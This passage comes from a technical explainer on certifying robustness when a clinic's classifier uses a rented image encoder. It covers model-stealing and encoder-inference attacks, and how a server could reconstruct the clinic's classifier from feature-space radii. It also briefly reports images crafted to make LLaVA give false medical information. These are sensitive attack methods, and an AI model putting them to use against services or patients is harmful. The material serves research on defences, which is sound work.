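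A radius also contains little information. The server's search can return only 16,384 different values, or 14 bits, while a vector of 256 numbers at 32 bits each takes 8,192 bits. The ranges and linear bounds that would give tighter certificates disclose far more than a radius does. Encrypting the exchange would not remove the leak from the radius, because the client would still learn R.

#### The 2023 test

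Qu and colleagues also tested whether radii help in practice. They used StolenEncoder with 10,000 images from STL10 to copy their Tiny-ImageNet encoder, then measured how well a classifier built on the copy performed on CIFAR-10.

In the extended attack, the thief also picks a random R_F between 0.01 and 0.5 for each image and asks the server for R. The thief then applies one random change of length R to the image. This change provably cannot move the original encoder's feature vector by more than R_F, so training penalizes the copy if its vector moves further, with a weight γ setting the strength of the penalty.

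| γ | Queries | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (features only) | 10,000 | 62.3% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 62.6% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 63.4% |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 61.5% |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 59.4% |

The best result with radii was 1.1 points higher but took twice as many queries. A thief could probably have gained more by using the extra 10,000 queries on new images.

However, this result comes from one encoder, one downstream data set and one rather weak way of using the radii. R is a guarantee against the most harmful change, while a random change usually has little effect. If the encoder were linear, a random change of length R would typically move its vector by only R_F/√3072, or about a fiftieth of R_F. The penalty would hardly ever apply unless the copy was about fifty times as sensitive as the original. A better attack could search for the change that moves the copy's vector the most,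 which is easy for a thief who holds the copy's weights. The thief could also run CROWN on the copy and train the copy to give the same radii as the server.

The test also measured only accuracy on unaltered images. Radii describe the encoder's stability, so they seem most likely to help a thief copy that stability, which the provider obtained by training with the spectral-norm penalty. Comparing the average certified radius of clients using the two copies would have tested this. The result is mildly reassuring about the attack that Qu and colleagues tried, but it doesn't show how much a better attack could achieve.

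### Finding out which encoder a client uses

If the clinic puts its own classifier online, strangers can also use its answers to work out which encoder it uses. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that identifies the encoder behind such a service from a list of candidates. The attacker needs only query access to the service and to each candidate.

The attack uses pairs of very different images that have nearly the same feature vector under one encoder but not under others. For each candidate encoder, the attacker takes ten ordinary photographs and makes five attack images for each photograph. Each attack image starts as random noise, which the attacker adjusts step by step until the candidate gives it nearly the same vector as the photograph. The attacker then sends the photographs and attack images to the clinic's service and counts how often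 an attack image gets the same label as its photograph. If this happens much more often for one candidate than for the others, that candidate is probably the hidden encoder.

Fu and colleagues built 18 image classifiers from six encoders and three data sets, and the attack identified the encoder in 16 cases. In the other two, it returned no match. When they removed the true encoder from the list of candidates in six of the cases, the attack wrongly identified another candidate once. It also identified the encoder inside LLaVA.

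Making the attack images takes a million queries per candidate, which comes to $100 at the $0.0001 per image that Google and Microsoft charged in May 2025. The attacker can reuse the images against any number of services. RDA's 25,000 queries would cost $2.50 at the same price.

This attack mainly harms the client, since the provider's weights stay secret. To steal one client's classifier, Fu and colleagues sent it 50,000 images and trained a copy on the answers. A copy built on the correct encoder classified 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 77% for one built on a wrong encoder and 19% for one without a pre-trained encoder. They also made harmless-looking mosaic images that caused LLaVA to give false medical information. This required the encoder's weights, which were public. An attacker facing a commercial encoder would have to steal a copy first or use many queries.

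Compressing incoming images as JPEG files stopped the attack in two test cases, but it worked again when Fu and colleagues enlarged the attack images before sending them. Compression also affects certification. A clinic that smooths photographs through a features-only service can treat the compression, like rounding, as part of its classifier. In the two-query service, R would apply only to changes in the compressed photograph. Because JPEG rounds values, a tiny change to the original can become a larger one after compression, so the original would have no certificate.

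Fu and colleagues also suggest building a service on several encoders, and this can work with certificates. With two encoders, the clinic can join their feature vectors, compute R_F for the combined vector and send R_F/√2 to each provider. The smaller of the two returned radii is valid because neither half of the vector can move by R_F/√2 or more.

### Defences and their effect on certificates

#### Limiting and monitoring queries

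Limiting queries doesn't change the feature vectors, so existing certificates remain valid. But smoothing through a features-only service takes up to 100,000 queries per photograph, while RDA can copy a small encoder with only 2,500 to 25,000. Any limit low enough to prevent this copying would also prevent a client from certifying even one photograph with 100,000 queries. Wu and colleagues suggest rejecting long runs of similar queries, but this would also block smoothing, which sends many noisy copies of the same photograph.

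A two-query client needs far fewer queries, but a query limit still could not distinguish a thief from a clinic with 3,000 training photographs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which concerns language models, notes that a thief's queries can look harmless individually and suspicious only as a group. It is also unclear how strict a limit should be. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) calls for more studies of attackers with very limited capabilities, to show how dangerous model stealing is in practice.

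*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) tracks the variety of a user's queries instead of their number. A clinic's photographs of moles have similar feature vectors, while a thief needs vectors from all over the feature space. B4B divides this space into buckets, tracks the share each user has reached and adds noise that grows exponentially with that share. Honest users should notice little noise, while a thief's answers become steadily less useful.

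#### Changing the feature vectors

Noise can invalidate a certificate, because the clinic's classifier no longer receives f(x). The clinic can correct for this if the provider guarantees that the noise never moves a vector by more than η. The vectors for the original and altered photographs can then each be off by up to η, so the clinic should send R_F − 2η instead of R_F. If R_F is 0.5 and η is 0.05, it sends 0.4 and gets a smaller but valid radius.

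B4B uses Gaussian noise, which has no maximum length, so the clinic would have to know the current noise level and accept a small chance of error. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0016 per feature for a user who has reached 10% of the buckets, and 0.11 for one who has reached 50%. At 10%, the noise on a vector of 256 features is shorter than 0.03 with 99.9% probability, so a client with an R_F of 0.5 loses little. At 50%, its typical length is 1.8 and no certificate is possible. B4B also causes a problem for smoothing through a features-only service, because its noise can grow while the client is still sending copies. The theorem allows random noise in the answers only if the noise follows the same distribution for every copy.

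B4B also applies a different transformation to each user's vectors, so a thief cannot simply pool answers from several accounts. Shuffling the features or adding constant entries preserves all distances and leaves R_F unchanged. Other linear transformations can stretch the vector, but the server can treat them as an extra last layer and certify them together with the encoder. The client must get the same transformation during both training and use.

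Simpler ways of changing the vectors protect the encoder poorly:

- **Rounding.** Liu and colleagues found that this did not make the stolen encoder worse. It still reduces certificates. Rounding 256 features to two decimal places can add up to 0.16 to the distance between two vectors, which the client must subtract from R_F.
- **Keeping only the largest features.** This made the copy worse only by making the original worse too. It also breaks the usual certificate, because a tiny change can alter which features the service keeps and make the vector jump. The server would have to prove that the selection stays the same for all changes up to size R.

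A thief can also undo much of what a defence does to the vectors. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize which defence a service uses, and other networks to restore the original vectors. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of StolenEncoder's copy from 65% to 77% against rounding and from 62% to 79% against noise. When they had not trained on noise beforehand, accuracy rose less, from 61% to 71%. The restored vectors are only approximate, so an honest client could not recover its certificate this way.

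The provider can safely make radii less informative by rounding them down, since any number below a valid radius is also valid. Rounding to the nearest value could produce a radius that is too large.

#### Watermarks

A watermark may help the provider prove that a copy came from its encoder, though it does not prevent stealing. One kind trains the encoder to produce recognizable outputs for images containing a secret pattern, but the copy may not produce them. In a test by Wu and colleagues, the watermark worked on 99.87% of images with the original encoder and 17.04% with the copy.

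Certificates remain valid for an encoder with this kind of watermark, because the server computes them from the weights it uses. They also rule out some watermarks, since a pattern that changes the input by less than R cannot alter the client's label. This is unlikely to matter at present, because even a one-pixel pattern can have a size of 1, well above the average radii in these experiments.

Researchers are still developing watermarks for services that return text features. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) proposes one that takes the text's meaning into account. If a watermark changes the returned vectors, the provider has to include that change in the certificate. This is easiest when the watermark is a linear transformation, as in the earlier method WET, because the server can again certify it as an extra layer.

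## What does the server learn about the client's data and classifier?

The clinic wants to hide its patients' photographs and its classifier g from the provider. Both kinds of service expose the photographs completely. The weights of g never leave the clinic, but a two-query client sends the server a feature-space radius R_F for each photograph, which measures how far the photograph's feature vector lies from g's decision boundary. The server already knows the feature vectors, so with enough of these distances it may be able to work out where the boundary is.

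### The photographs

The server receives every photograph as an ordinary image, first the training photographs and later those of each new patient. The clinic never sends its labels, but a provider with its own mole classifier could guess them. Qu and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest local differential privacy, secure hardware and cryptography as possible approaches.

A client that smooths its photographs through a features-only service sends only noisy copies, but the server can remove most of the noise by averaging them. Averaging N copies divides the noise by √N. With σ = 0.5, where 1 is the full brightness range, a single copy is mostly noise. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.1 for the 25 copies of each training photograph, and to 0.0016, or 0.4 of a brightness level out of 255, for the 100,000 copies used for a certificate. From the certificate copies, the server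 can recover nearly four in five pixel values exactly by rounding each average to the nearest level.

### How R_F can give away a linear classifier

Suppose that g is linear and has two labels. It returns "refer" if w·v + b is positive and "leave" if it is negative. Scaling w and b by the same positive number changes no label, so we can take w to have length 1. The distance from v to the boundary is then

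R_F = |w·v + b|

The server computed v itself and receives R_F with the second query, so only w and b are unknown. Take three photographs with two features each, and suppose that the server knows they all lie on the same side of the boundary:

- v = (3, 1) and R_F = 1.6, so 3w₁ + w₂ + b = 1.6
- v = (1, 2) and R_F = 1.2, so w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 1.2
- v = (2, 2) and R_F = 1.8, so 2w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 1.8

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives w₁ = 0.6. Subtracting the first from the third gives w₂ − w₁ = 0.2, so w₂ = 0.8 and b = −1. If all three photographs lie on the other side of the boundary, every sign flips but the boundary doesn't move. The server therefore knows the clinic's classifier except for which side means "refer", which it could learn from one known diagnosis.

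With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 photographs are enough if no hyperplane contains all their feature vectors. The encoder that Qu and colleagues tested returns 256 features, so 257 such photographs are enough.

#### When the server does not know the sides

The server can sometimes work out from the radii which photographs share a label. No boundary passes within R_F of v, so every point in the ball of radius R_F around v has the same label. If the balls around two feature vectors overlap, both vectors have the same label. In the example, (1, 2) and (2, 2) are 1 apart and their radii add up to 3.0, while (3, 1) and (2, 2) are 1.41 apart and their radii add up to 3.4. Both pairs of balls overlap, so all three photographs have the same label. This reasoning works for any classifier with valid radii, linear or not, though with 256 features and small radii the balls may seldom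 overlap.

Otherwise the server knows each |w·v + b| but not its sign. Recovering w and b from these absolute values is a real phase retrieval problem. Appending a 1 to each feature vector v lets us combine w and b into one unknown vector u with M = d + 1 entries. Mixon (2014) shows in *Phase Transitions in Phase Retrieval* that 2M − 1 measurements determine every possible u up to its sign, except for unlucky choices of the known vectors, and that fewer never do. He credits the result to Balan, Casazza and Edidin (2006). Here that means 2(d + 1) − 1 photographs, or 513 for 256 features.

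To see that 2M − 1 known vectors are enough, suppose that u and u′ give the same magnitudes. Then each known vector's products with u and u′ are either equal or opposite, so the vector is perpendicular to u − u′ or to u + u′. At least M of the 2M − 1 vectors must be perpendicular to the same one of these two. If the vectors are in general position, only the zero vector is perpendicular to M of them, so u′ is either u or −u.

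The server often needs fewer photographs because it also knows that w has length 1. If it did not know the sides in the example, it could try the other three combinations of signs and reject them all, since they would give w a length of 4.0, 4.4 or 7.1.

That approach needs too many trials with 257 photographs, because there are 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Fickus, Mixon and colleagues (2013) prove in *Phase retrieval from very few measurements* that recovery from only M + 1 magnitudes can be NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases probably needs extra measurements. But according to *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021), an efficient algorithm recovers u from M + 1 magnitudes if the known vectors are Gaussian and the noise is exponentially small. An earlier method needs about 1.128M magnitudes, or 290 photographs here. Real feature vectors are not Gaussian,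 so these counts are only a rough guide.

The square of R_F is a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries of u. When M = 257, there are 33,153 such products, so the server could treat each one as a separate unknown and use linear algebra to solve for all of them from 33,153 photographs. A large client might send that many, but a small clinic probably would not.

The closest published attack uses *counterfactuals*, which are the smallest changes to an input that would alter its label. Some services return them as explanations. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual reveals a linear classifier completely if the service measures the change by Euclidean length. The change is perpendicular to the boundary, which gives the direction of w, and it ends on the boundary, which gives b. In the example, the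 counterfactual for (3, 1) is (2.04, −0.28). R_F is the length of that change without its direction, so the server needs hundreds of photographs instead of one.

#### A server that returns false feature vectors

So far we have assumed a semi-honest server. A dishonest server could choose the vectors itself, since the clinic computes R_F for whatever vector it receives. The server could return a vector v₀ for one photograph and then, for each of the next 256, return v₀ with a different feature increased by a small amount t. If t is less than the first R_F, all 257 vectors lie on the same side of the decision boundary. The change in R_F divided by t is then the weight of the altered feature, up to a common sign, and the server needs no phase retrieval. The clinic might notice, because 257 different patients would have almost identical feature vectors.

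### What makes the attack harder in practice

The calculation above assumes a linear classifier, two labels and exact distances. Nobody appears to have tried the attack on a real two-query service, so it is unclear how well it would work when these assumptions fail.

- **Nonlinear classifiers.** The classifier that Qu and colleagues tested was a small neural network. The boundary of such a network consists of many flat pieces, and even an exact R_F measures only the distance to the nearest one. The server would not know which photographs belong to which piece. It could still train a copy of g to reproduce the radii.
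- **More labels.** With ten labels, R_F is the distance to the nearest of several boundaries, which again leaves the server to guess which one.
- **Loose bounds.** Because CROWN's bounds are usually loose for a network, each equation becomes an inequality, |w·v + b| ≥ R_F, which tells the server less.
- **Sampling noise.** If g is linear, smoothing the feature vector gives σΦ⁻¹(p) = |w·v + b| when p is the exact probability, so smoothing by itself hides nothing. The error comes from estimating p. With σ = 0.5, N = 100,000 and a true distance of 0.5, the reported radius is about 0.493, give or take 0.002. The shortfall of 0.007 comes from the confidence bound, and a server that knows the clinic's settings can correct for it. With N = 100, the random error is about 0.08.
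- **The ceiling on smoothed radii.** With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, no radius exceeds 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so all three photographs in the example would very probably get a radius of 0.95. The server would learn only that each is at least that far from the boundary.

The random error would defeat an algorithm that tolerates only exponentially small noise, but not necessarily other methods. Bandeira, Cahill and colleagues (2013), in *Saving phase*, show that with enough random Gaussian measurements, small errors in the magnitudes very probably cause only small errors in the answer. A clinic with a linear classifier and thousands of certificates should therefore assume that the provider can approximate its classifier. A clinic with a small neural network is harder to attack but has no proof of safety.

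The clinic can also train g with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. This limits what a stolen classifier would reveal about the clinic's patients. Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier this way on features from CLIP's encoder and reached 95.6% accuracy on STL10. With the same privacy guarantee, a linear classifier on raw pixels reached 23.7% and a deep network trained from scratch reached 14.2%. The provider has already seen the training photographs, so the guarantee mainly protects their labels from it.

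### How the clinic can avoid sending R_F

The clinic can safely round R_F down before sending it, just as the provider can round down R, but the provider can still estimate the direction of w from the rounded values. If the clinic rounds the three radii in the example down to multiples of 0.5, it sends 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Solving the same equations gives w = (0.5, 0.5), which is only 8 degrees from the true direction. More photographs would narrow the range of possible directions further. Rounding also reduces the clinic's radius by up to 17%.

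A better method is to send numbers that do not depend on g. For every photograph, the clinic could ask the server to convert the same list of radii, such as 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and then use only the answer for the largest radius that does not exceed its R_F. The server would learn nothing about g from these queries and would not have to change its software. The clinic must send the whole list even when its R_F is too small for any answer to be useful, because leaving out a query would show that the photograph is close to the boundary.

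The server could also return a table of upper bounds on how far the feature vector can move, with one bound for each radius r in a fixed list. The clinic could then search the table on its own machine for the largest r whose bound is below R_F. The server's algorithm already computes such a bound for each r that it tries. The next table compares the options for the earlier two-pixel encoder, where R_F was 1.061 and the server's bound was 2.062r.

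| What the clinic sends with the photograph | What the server learns about g | Queries | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact R_F, 1.061 | The distance to the boundary | 2 | 0.514 |
| R_F rounded down to 1.0 | The distance to within 0.5 | 2 | 0.485 |
| 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | Nothing | 5 | 0.485 |
| Nothing, and the server returns bounds for r = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on | Nothing | 1 | 0.500 |

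A table with 100 entries would take about seven times as much server time as the current search, which tries 14 values. Each answer would disclose more about the encoder, but a client of the existing service can already collect the same information by repeating the second query with different radii. The clinic could also keep the table and use it to recertify its old photographs after retraining g.

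Other designs achieve the same thing if the provider is willing to change its encoder. The clinic can then finish the certificate itself, using either a known Lipschitz constant or the robustness score from Feature-Space Smoothing.

The case for all these remedies is mathematical. The same proof as before shows that the certificates stay valid, and the server cannot learn about g from messages that do not depend on it, though none of the remedies hides the photograph from the server. Xia and colleagues have measured the radii that their smoothed encoders give, but no one seems to have tested the fixed list or the table in a working service.

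### Adding noise to the photograph

To hide a photograph from the server, the clinic could send only one noisy version of it. *Local differential privacy* measures how well this protects the photograph. A method satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two possible inputs, the probabilities of sending any given message differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means the server can infer less.

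Hiding a whole photograph this way takes so much noise that no encoder could extract anything useful from the result. Two 32-by-32 colour images can be up to √3072 ≈ 55 apart when brightness runs from 0 to 1. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, a privacy budget of 1 (with a failure probability of 0.00001) then requires a σ of about 270 times the full brightness range.

It is easier to protect each pixel value separately. The simplest method, randomized response, sends the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 255) and otherwise a random one of the other 255 values. With a budget of 1, 1% of values would be correct, and with a budget of 5, 37%. *LDP-Slicing* (2026) describes the result as almost pure noise and proposes randomizing the eight binary digits of each value separately, with more of the budget for the digits that affect the value most. With a budget of 5, the clinic could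 assign 3 to the first digit and 2 to the second. The first digit would then be correct 95% of the time and the second 88%, while the other six would be random. However, the guarantee applies to one pixel value at a time. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the server might still recognize the picture.

The choice of noise also affects the certificate. If the clinic adds Gaussian noise once, a change to the original photograph changes the noisy version by the same amount, so the server's R also holds for the original as long as the noise stays the same. Randomizing binary digits doesn't preserve the size of changes. The brightness levels 127 and 128 differ in all eight digits, so if the method flips only the first digit, it sends 255 for 127 and 0 for 128. A change of one level in the photograph then becomes a change of 255 levels in what the server receives, and R gives no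 useful guarantee for the original.

#### Running part of the encoder at the clinic

The clinic would need less noise if it could add the noise to the feature vector, which has far fewer numbers than the photograph. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this approach and proves that it protects the image itself, provided that the encoder is public and runs on the client's own machine. The guarantee does not apply to a server that receives the raw image first. The clinic cannot meet the conditions on the encoder because its provider keeps the encoder secret.

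As a compromise, the provider could release only the first few layers. The clinic would run them locally, add noise to the output and send the noisy output to the server. An earlier method, Shredder, learns suitable noise for this kind of split. Certification could still work in principle. The server would convert R_F into a radius on the numbers it received, and the clinic, which holds the first layers, would convert that into a radius on the photograph. But the provider would no longer keep the whole model secret, and each conversion makes the radius smaller.

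Methods that hide the photograph by degrading it have not been tested for certification through a rented encoder. They would probably weaken the certificates considerably, because a client that receives only features gets small certified radii from an encoder that was not trained on noise, even when it votes over many noisy copies. Secure computation and trusted hardware are meant to hide the photograph without degrading it.

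### What a certified label reveals to outsiders

Certified robustness can itself provide a kind of privacy against someone other than the server. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, consider an observer who sees only the label, such as a person who glances at the clinic's screen. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within distance R of x gets the same label as x. R is the usual certified radius, reinterpreted as a measure of privacy because the observer cannot use the label to tell x from other inputs within that distance.

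Jin and colleagues express this as a guessing game. The observer picks an input x′ within distance R of x, sees the label of one of the two, and guesses which input it belongs to. With probability at least 1 − α, the labels are the same and the guess is right half the time. If the labels differ, the guess might always be right. The chance of success is therefore at most (1 − α)/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2, which is 50.5% for α = 0.01.

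The first test used 100,000 medical insurance records. A classifier predicted whether a patient was at high risk, and an attacker who knew everything about the patient except their age tried to infer the age from a "high risk" label. The attacker had access to the model and searched for the range of ages, up to 60, that would give the same label. Without smoothing, the median range was 23.50 years. The table shows the results with smoothing and 5,000 noisy copies per prediction.

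| σ | Median range of possible ages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.42 years | 99.86% |
| 0.6 | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| 1.0 | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

The gain is modest. Widening the range by six and a half years lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, and light smoothing did not widen it at all.

The results were much better against *model inversion*, in which an attacker sends artificial images to a face classifier and adjusts them until they resemble a person in the training data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded for 73% of the people targeted. Voting over 100 noisy copies reduced this to 21% at σ = 0.05, with accuracy still at 98.4%, and to 4% at σ = 0.1. Training with differential privacy reduced the attack's success to 17% only when accuracy fell to 61.7%, while smoothing reached the same level at 95.0% accuracy. These measurements against one attack are not guarantees,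 because the classifier in this test returned a label even when the vote was too close to certify.

Smoothing did not prevent an attacker from training a copy of the classifier. The copy became less accurate as σ increased, but so did the original.

Robust Privacy hides nothing from the encoder's provider, which receives the photograph itself. Its protection for images is also slight at the radii reported so far. At a radius of 0.171 on a 32-by-32 photograph, the guarantee covers only changes that a person could hardly see, so a label may still help to tell one patient's photograph from another's.

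The bound also assumes that the clinic keeps its radii private. Two nearby photographs with the same label usually have different radii, so publishing the radius with the label would help an observer tell them apart. It could also suggest whose photographs the clinic used for training. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that classifiers generally have larger certified radii on their training images than on other images. The researchers also trained twelve shadow models as stand-ins for the original classifiers, without using any of the tested images, and the same difference appeared in eleven of them. In one shadow model, the average radius was 0.182 for the original classifier's training images and 0.085 for the others. Among the original classifiers, the gap tended to grow with overfitting, which is a particular risk for a clinic with only a few thousand photographs.

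## Can the two sides compute a certificate without showing each other their inputs?

In a two-query service, the provider sees every photograph and feature-space radius, and the certificates are smaller than those computed from both networks at once. *Secure two-party computation*, in which two parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other, could solve both problems. The provider would contribute the encoder's weights and the clinic the photograph and its classifier, and only the clinic would see the certificate.

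### Arithmetic on shared secrets

The basic tool is *additive secret sharing*. The owner of a number splits it into two parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends the other. Sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Suppose the limit is 100 and the clinic wants to share a pixel value of 6. It picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 19, sends that to the provider and keeps 87, because 19 + 87 = 106, which wraps around to 6. The provider learns nothing from the 19, since every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely whatever the pixel value was.

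To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own shares, and no messages are necessary. Multiplication is harder. It uses random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, which a *dealer* has prepared and shared in advance. To multiply x by y, the two sides reveal x − a and y − b to each other. This is safe because neither side knows a or b. The product is then

xy = c + (y − b)·a + (x − a)·b + (x − a)(y − b)

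The differences are now public, so each side can calculate its share of the product alone. In this example, the product is one of the encoder's weights times the pixel value.

| | Provider's share | Clinic's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weight x | 61 | 46 | 7 |
| Pixel value y | 19 | 87 | 6 |
| a | 71 | 32 | 3 |
| b | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| c = ab | 90 | 34 | 24 |
| Product xy | 40 | 2 | 42 |

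The revealed differences are 4 and −2. The provider calculates 90 − 2 × 71 + 4 × 50 + 4 × (−2) = 140, which wraps around to 40. The clinic calculates 34 − 2 × 32 + 4 × 58 = 202, which wraps around to 2. It leaves out the last term because only one side should add it. The shares add up to 42, and neither side has seen the other's number.

### Bound propagation on hidden numbers

Song and colleagues used secret sharing to build SecureCROWN, which they published in July 2026 and describe as the first privacy-preserving framework for verifying robustness. The model owner secret-shares its weights, and the data owner secret-shares an input, a perturbation size ε and the pair of labels to compare. Together they compute shares of CROWN's lower bound on the margin between the two labels. The model owner then sends its share of the bound to the data owner, who adds it to their own. If the total is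 positive, no change to the input up to size ε can make the rival label score higher.

CROWN mostly multiplies and adds matrices, which secret sharing handles well. But it also chooses lines for each neuron based on whether the neuron's interval [l, u] lies above, below or across zero, and on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. An ordinary program checks both and takes the matching branch. Here, neither side may learn which branch applies, because that would reveal something about the weights or the photograph. Translating these checks directly would require separate hidden comparisons for each neuron, which are slow.

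Song and colleagues replace the three cases for the interval with one formula for the slope of the upper line:

slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + ε_s)

The constant ε_s is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. For the earlier neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, as before. If l were 1, the slope would be 3/(3 + 0) = 1, and if u were negative, it would be 0. (All three values are very slightly rounded.)

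SecureCROWN gives the lower line this slope too, instead of 0 or 1, so the two lines differ only by a constant. If A is the coefficient of z after applying the slope, the lower bound on the margin needs a correction of −ReLU(−A) · ReLU(−l). The correction is zero when A is positive. In the earlier example, the margin was 4 − h, so A = −0.75 and the correction is −0.75 × 1. The bound is 4 − 0.75z − 0.75 = 3.25 − 0.75z, the same as before.

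Each ReLU still requires a hidden test of whether a number is negative, but every neuron now goes through the same steps, so the two sides can process neurons in large batches. They run the test with *function secret sharing*. The dealer gives each side a key, and each side applies its key to a masked version of the number. The two outputs are shares of 1 if the number is negative and of 0 otherwise, so neither side learns the answer.

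The slope also requires a division. The parties look up a rough estimate w of 1/x and improve it with the Newton–Raphson formula, which replaces w with w(2 − xw). If x = 4 and the estimate is 0.2, one step gives 0.24 and the next 0.2496, close to the true value of 0.25. Each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits, and SecureCROWN's first estimate is accurate enough to need only one step.

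### When the sign of a small number decides

SecureCROWN stores each number in 64 bits, with 26 of them for the fractional part, so every multiplication causes a small rounding error. These errors rarely matter in ordinary classification because the winning score is usually much higher than the others. But a certificate depends on whether the bound is above zero. If the correct bound is −0.00001 and rounding changes it to 0.00001, the clinic gets a false certificate.

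The constant ε_s causes a similar problem. With l = −1 and u = 3, the slope becomes 3/4.0001, or about 0.74998. At z = 3, the upper line reaches 2.99992, which is below the ReLU's value of 3, so it is no longer a true upper bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict could change when the bound is very close to zero, and leave a provably sound version to future work. They also show that rounding errors could grow exponentially with depth if the weights are large, though they did not observe this.

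SecureCROWN gave the same verdict as ordinary CROWN in every test. Song and colleagues tested eight networks, five for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, with up to 100 correctly classified images each. They included perturbation sizes at which ordinary CROWN could certify only some of the images. In one setting, SecureCROWN's bounds were off by 9% on average, but no image in that setting could be certified, so the errors did not change any verdicts. On one network, raising ε_s to 0.1, a thousand times its usual value, did not change the verdicts either.

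That is about 1,300 verdicts without a disagreement, which is consistent with an error rate of up to roughly 0.2% on similar images. CROWN's guarantee is normally deterministic, so having only statistical evidence is a real loss. A clinic could restore the deterministic guarantee by requiring the bound to exceed a safety margin instead of zero. To choose that margin, it would need a proven limit on the total error, which depends on the size of the provider's weights. The provider could publish an upper limit on their size without revealing the weights.

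### What SecureCROWN costs

The protocol took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. The largest network took 151 to 200 seconds. The table shows how much data some of the networks needed.

| Network | Data set | Data exchanged | Data prepared in advance | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | MNIST | 0.8 MB | 39 MB | 0.2 s |
| 5 layers of 256 | MNIST | 113 MB | 5.7 GB | 14 s |
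| 7 layers of 256 | MNIST | 239 MB | 11.9 GB | 29 s |
| 10 layers of 200 | CIFAR-10 | 604 MB | 31 GB | 71 s |

The dealer prepares random numbers and keys in advance. It can do this before anyone knows which photograph the clinic will certify, but every run uses up a new set.

One run tests one perturbation size against one rival label. A clinic with two labels might need 14 runs to find the radius for one photograph by binary search. With the largest network, those runs would take up to 47 minutes, 8.5 GB of traffic and about 430 GB of prepared data. The certified perturbations were also small. For the largest network, Song and colleagues used an ε of 0.001 for each pixel value, about a quarter of one brightness level, and certified 28 of 52 images.

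These networks are fully connected, meaning that every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The small encoder that Qu and colleagues tested is convolutional. SecureCROWN could in principle treat a convolution as a large matrix, but the protocol would have to process the whole matrix, which is mostly zeros. Song and colleagues estimate that this would require terabytes of communication for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Networks with attention, which include most large encoders, would first need better bounds even if privacy were not required.

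### Whom SecureCROWN requires each side to trust

SecureCROWN hides the weights from the data owner, and the input, ε and labels from the model owner. It does not hide the number of layers or their sizes. The proof assumes that both parties are semi-honest and that the dealer does not collude with either of them.

If the dealer helped the provider, the provider could recover the photographs. In the multiplication example, the clinic's pixel value was 6, b was 8 and the revealed difference was −2. A provider that knew b could add 8 to −2 and get the pixel value. The two sides can avoid using a dealer by generating the random numbers together, but this takes more computation and communication.

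A dishonest provider could also falsify the result. The clinic adds the provider's final share to its own, so if the true bound is −2, the provider can add 5 to its share and the clinic will see 3. Protocols with *malicious security* attach a secret check value to every share so that the other side can detect such changes. Song and colleagues estimated that, with general-purpose software, malicious security increases the time for the five-layer MNIST network from 183 to 586 seconds and the communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. Their semi-honest protocol needs only 4.3 seconds and 113 MB for the same task, so a specialized version with malicious security might be practical, but they have not built one.

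Even malicious security would not stop the provider from sharing the weights of a different, more robust encoder. Zhong and colleagues address that with zero-knowledge proofs that commit a provider to fixed weights.

### Adding the clinic's own classifier

In SecureCROWN, one party owns the whole model. The clinic and its provider each own part of one, but the protocol could probably handle this with little change, because after the first step the two sides work only with secret shares, and it does not matter who supplied the original numbers. The provider could secret-share the encoder's weights as the first layers, and the clinic could secret-share its classifier's weights as the last layers, along with the photograph. They would then run the same calculation on the combined network.

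The clinic would get the bound that CROWN gives with full access to both networks. In the earlier two-pixel example, this bound increased the certified radius from 0.514 to 0.728, though the gain was smaller in Qu and colleagues' experiments. The provider would also no longer receive R_F, so it could not use those distances to reconstruct the clinic's classifier.

Nobody appears to have tested this extension. The security proof by Song and colleagues would have to cover a model with two owners, and the provider would learn the size of the clinic's classifier. The clinic also needs feature vectors to train its classifier, and it would have to obtain these through a private protocol too. Otherwise the provider would see the clinic's 3,000 training photographs, and private certification would protect only new patients' photographs. Several private protocols exist for ordinary predictions, which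 require much less computation than a certificate.

### What the exact bound reveals

A secure protocol hides everything except its output, and SecureCROWN outputs an exact number. If the clinic in the two-pixel example could run the extended protocol with Euclidean perturbations, it would receive the value of 1.5 − 2.062ε. Setting ε = 0 would reveal the exact margin of 1.5, and setting ε = 0.5 would give 0.469, from which the clinic could work out the combined sensitivity of 2.062.

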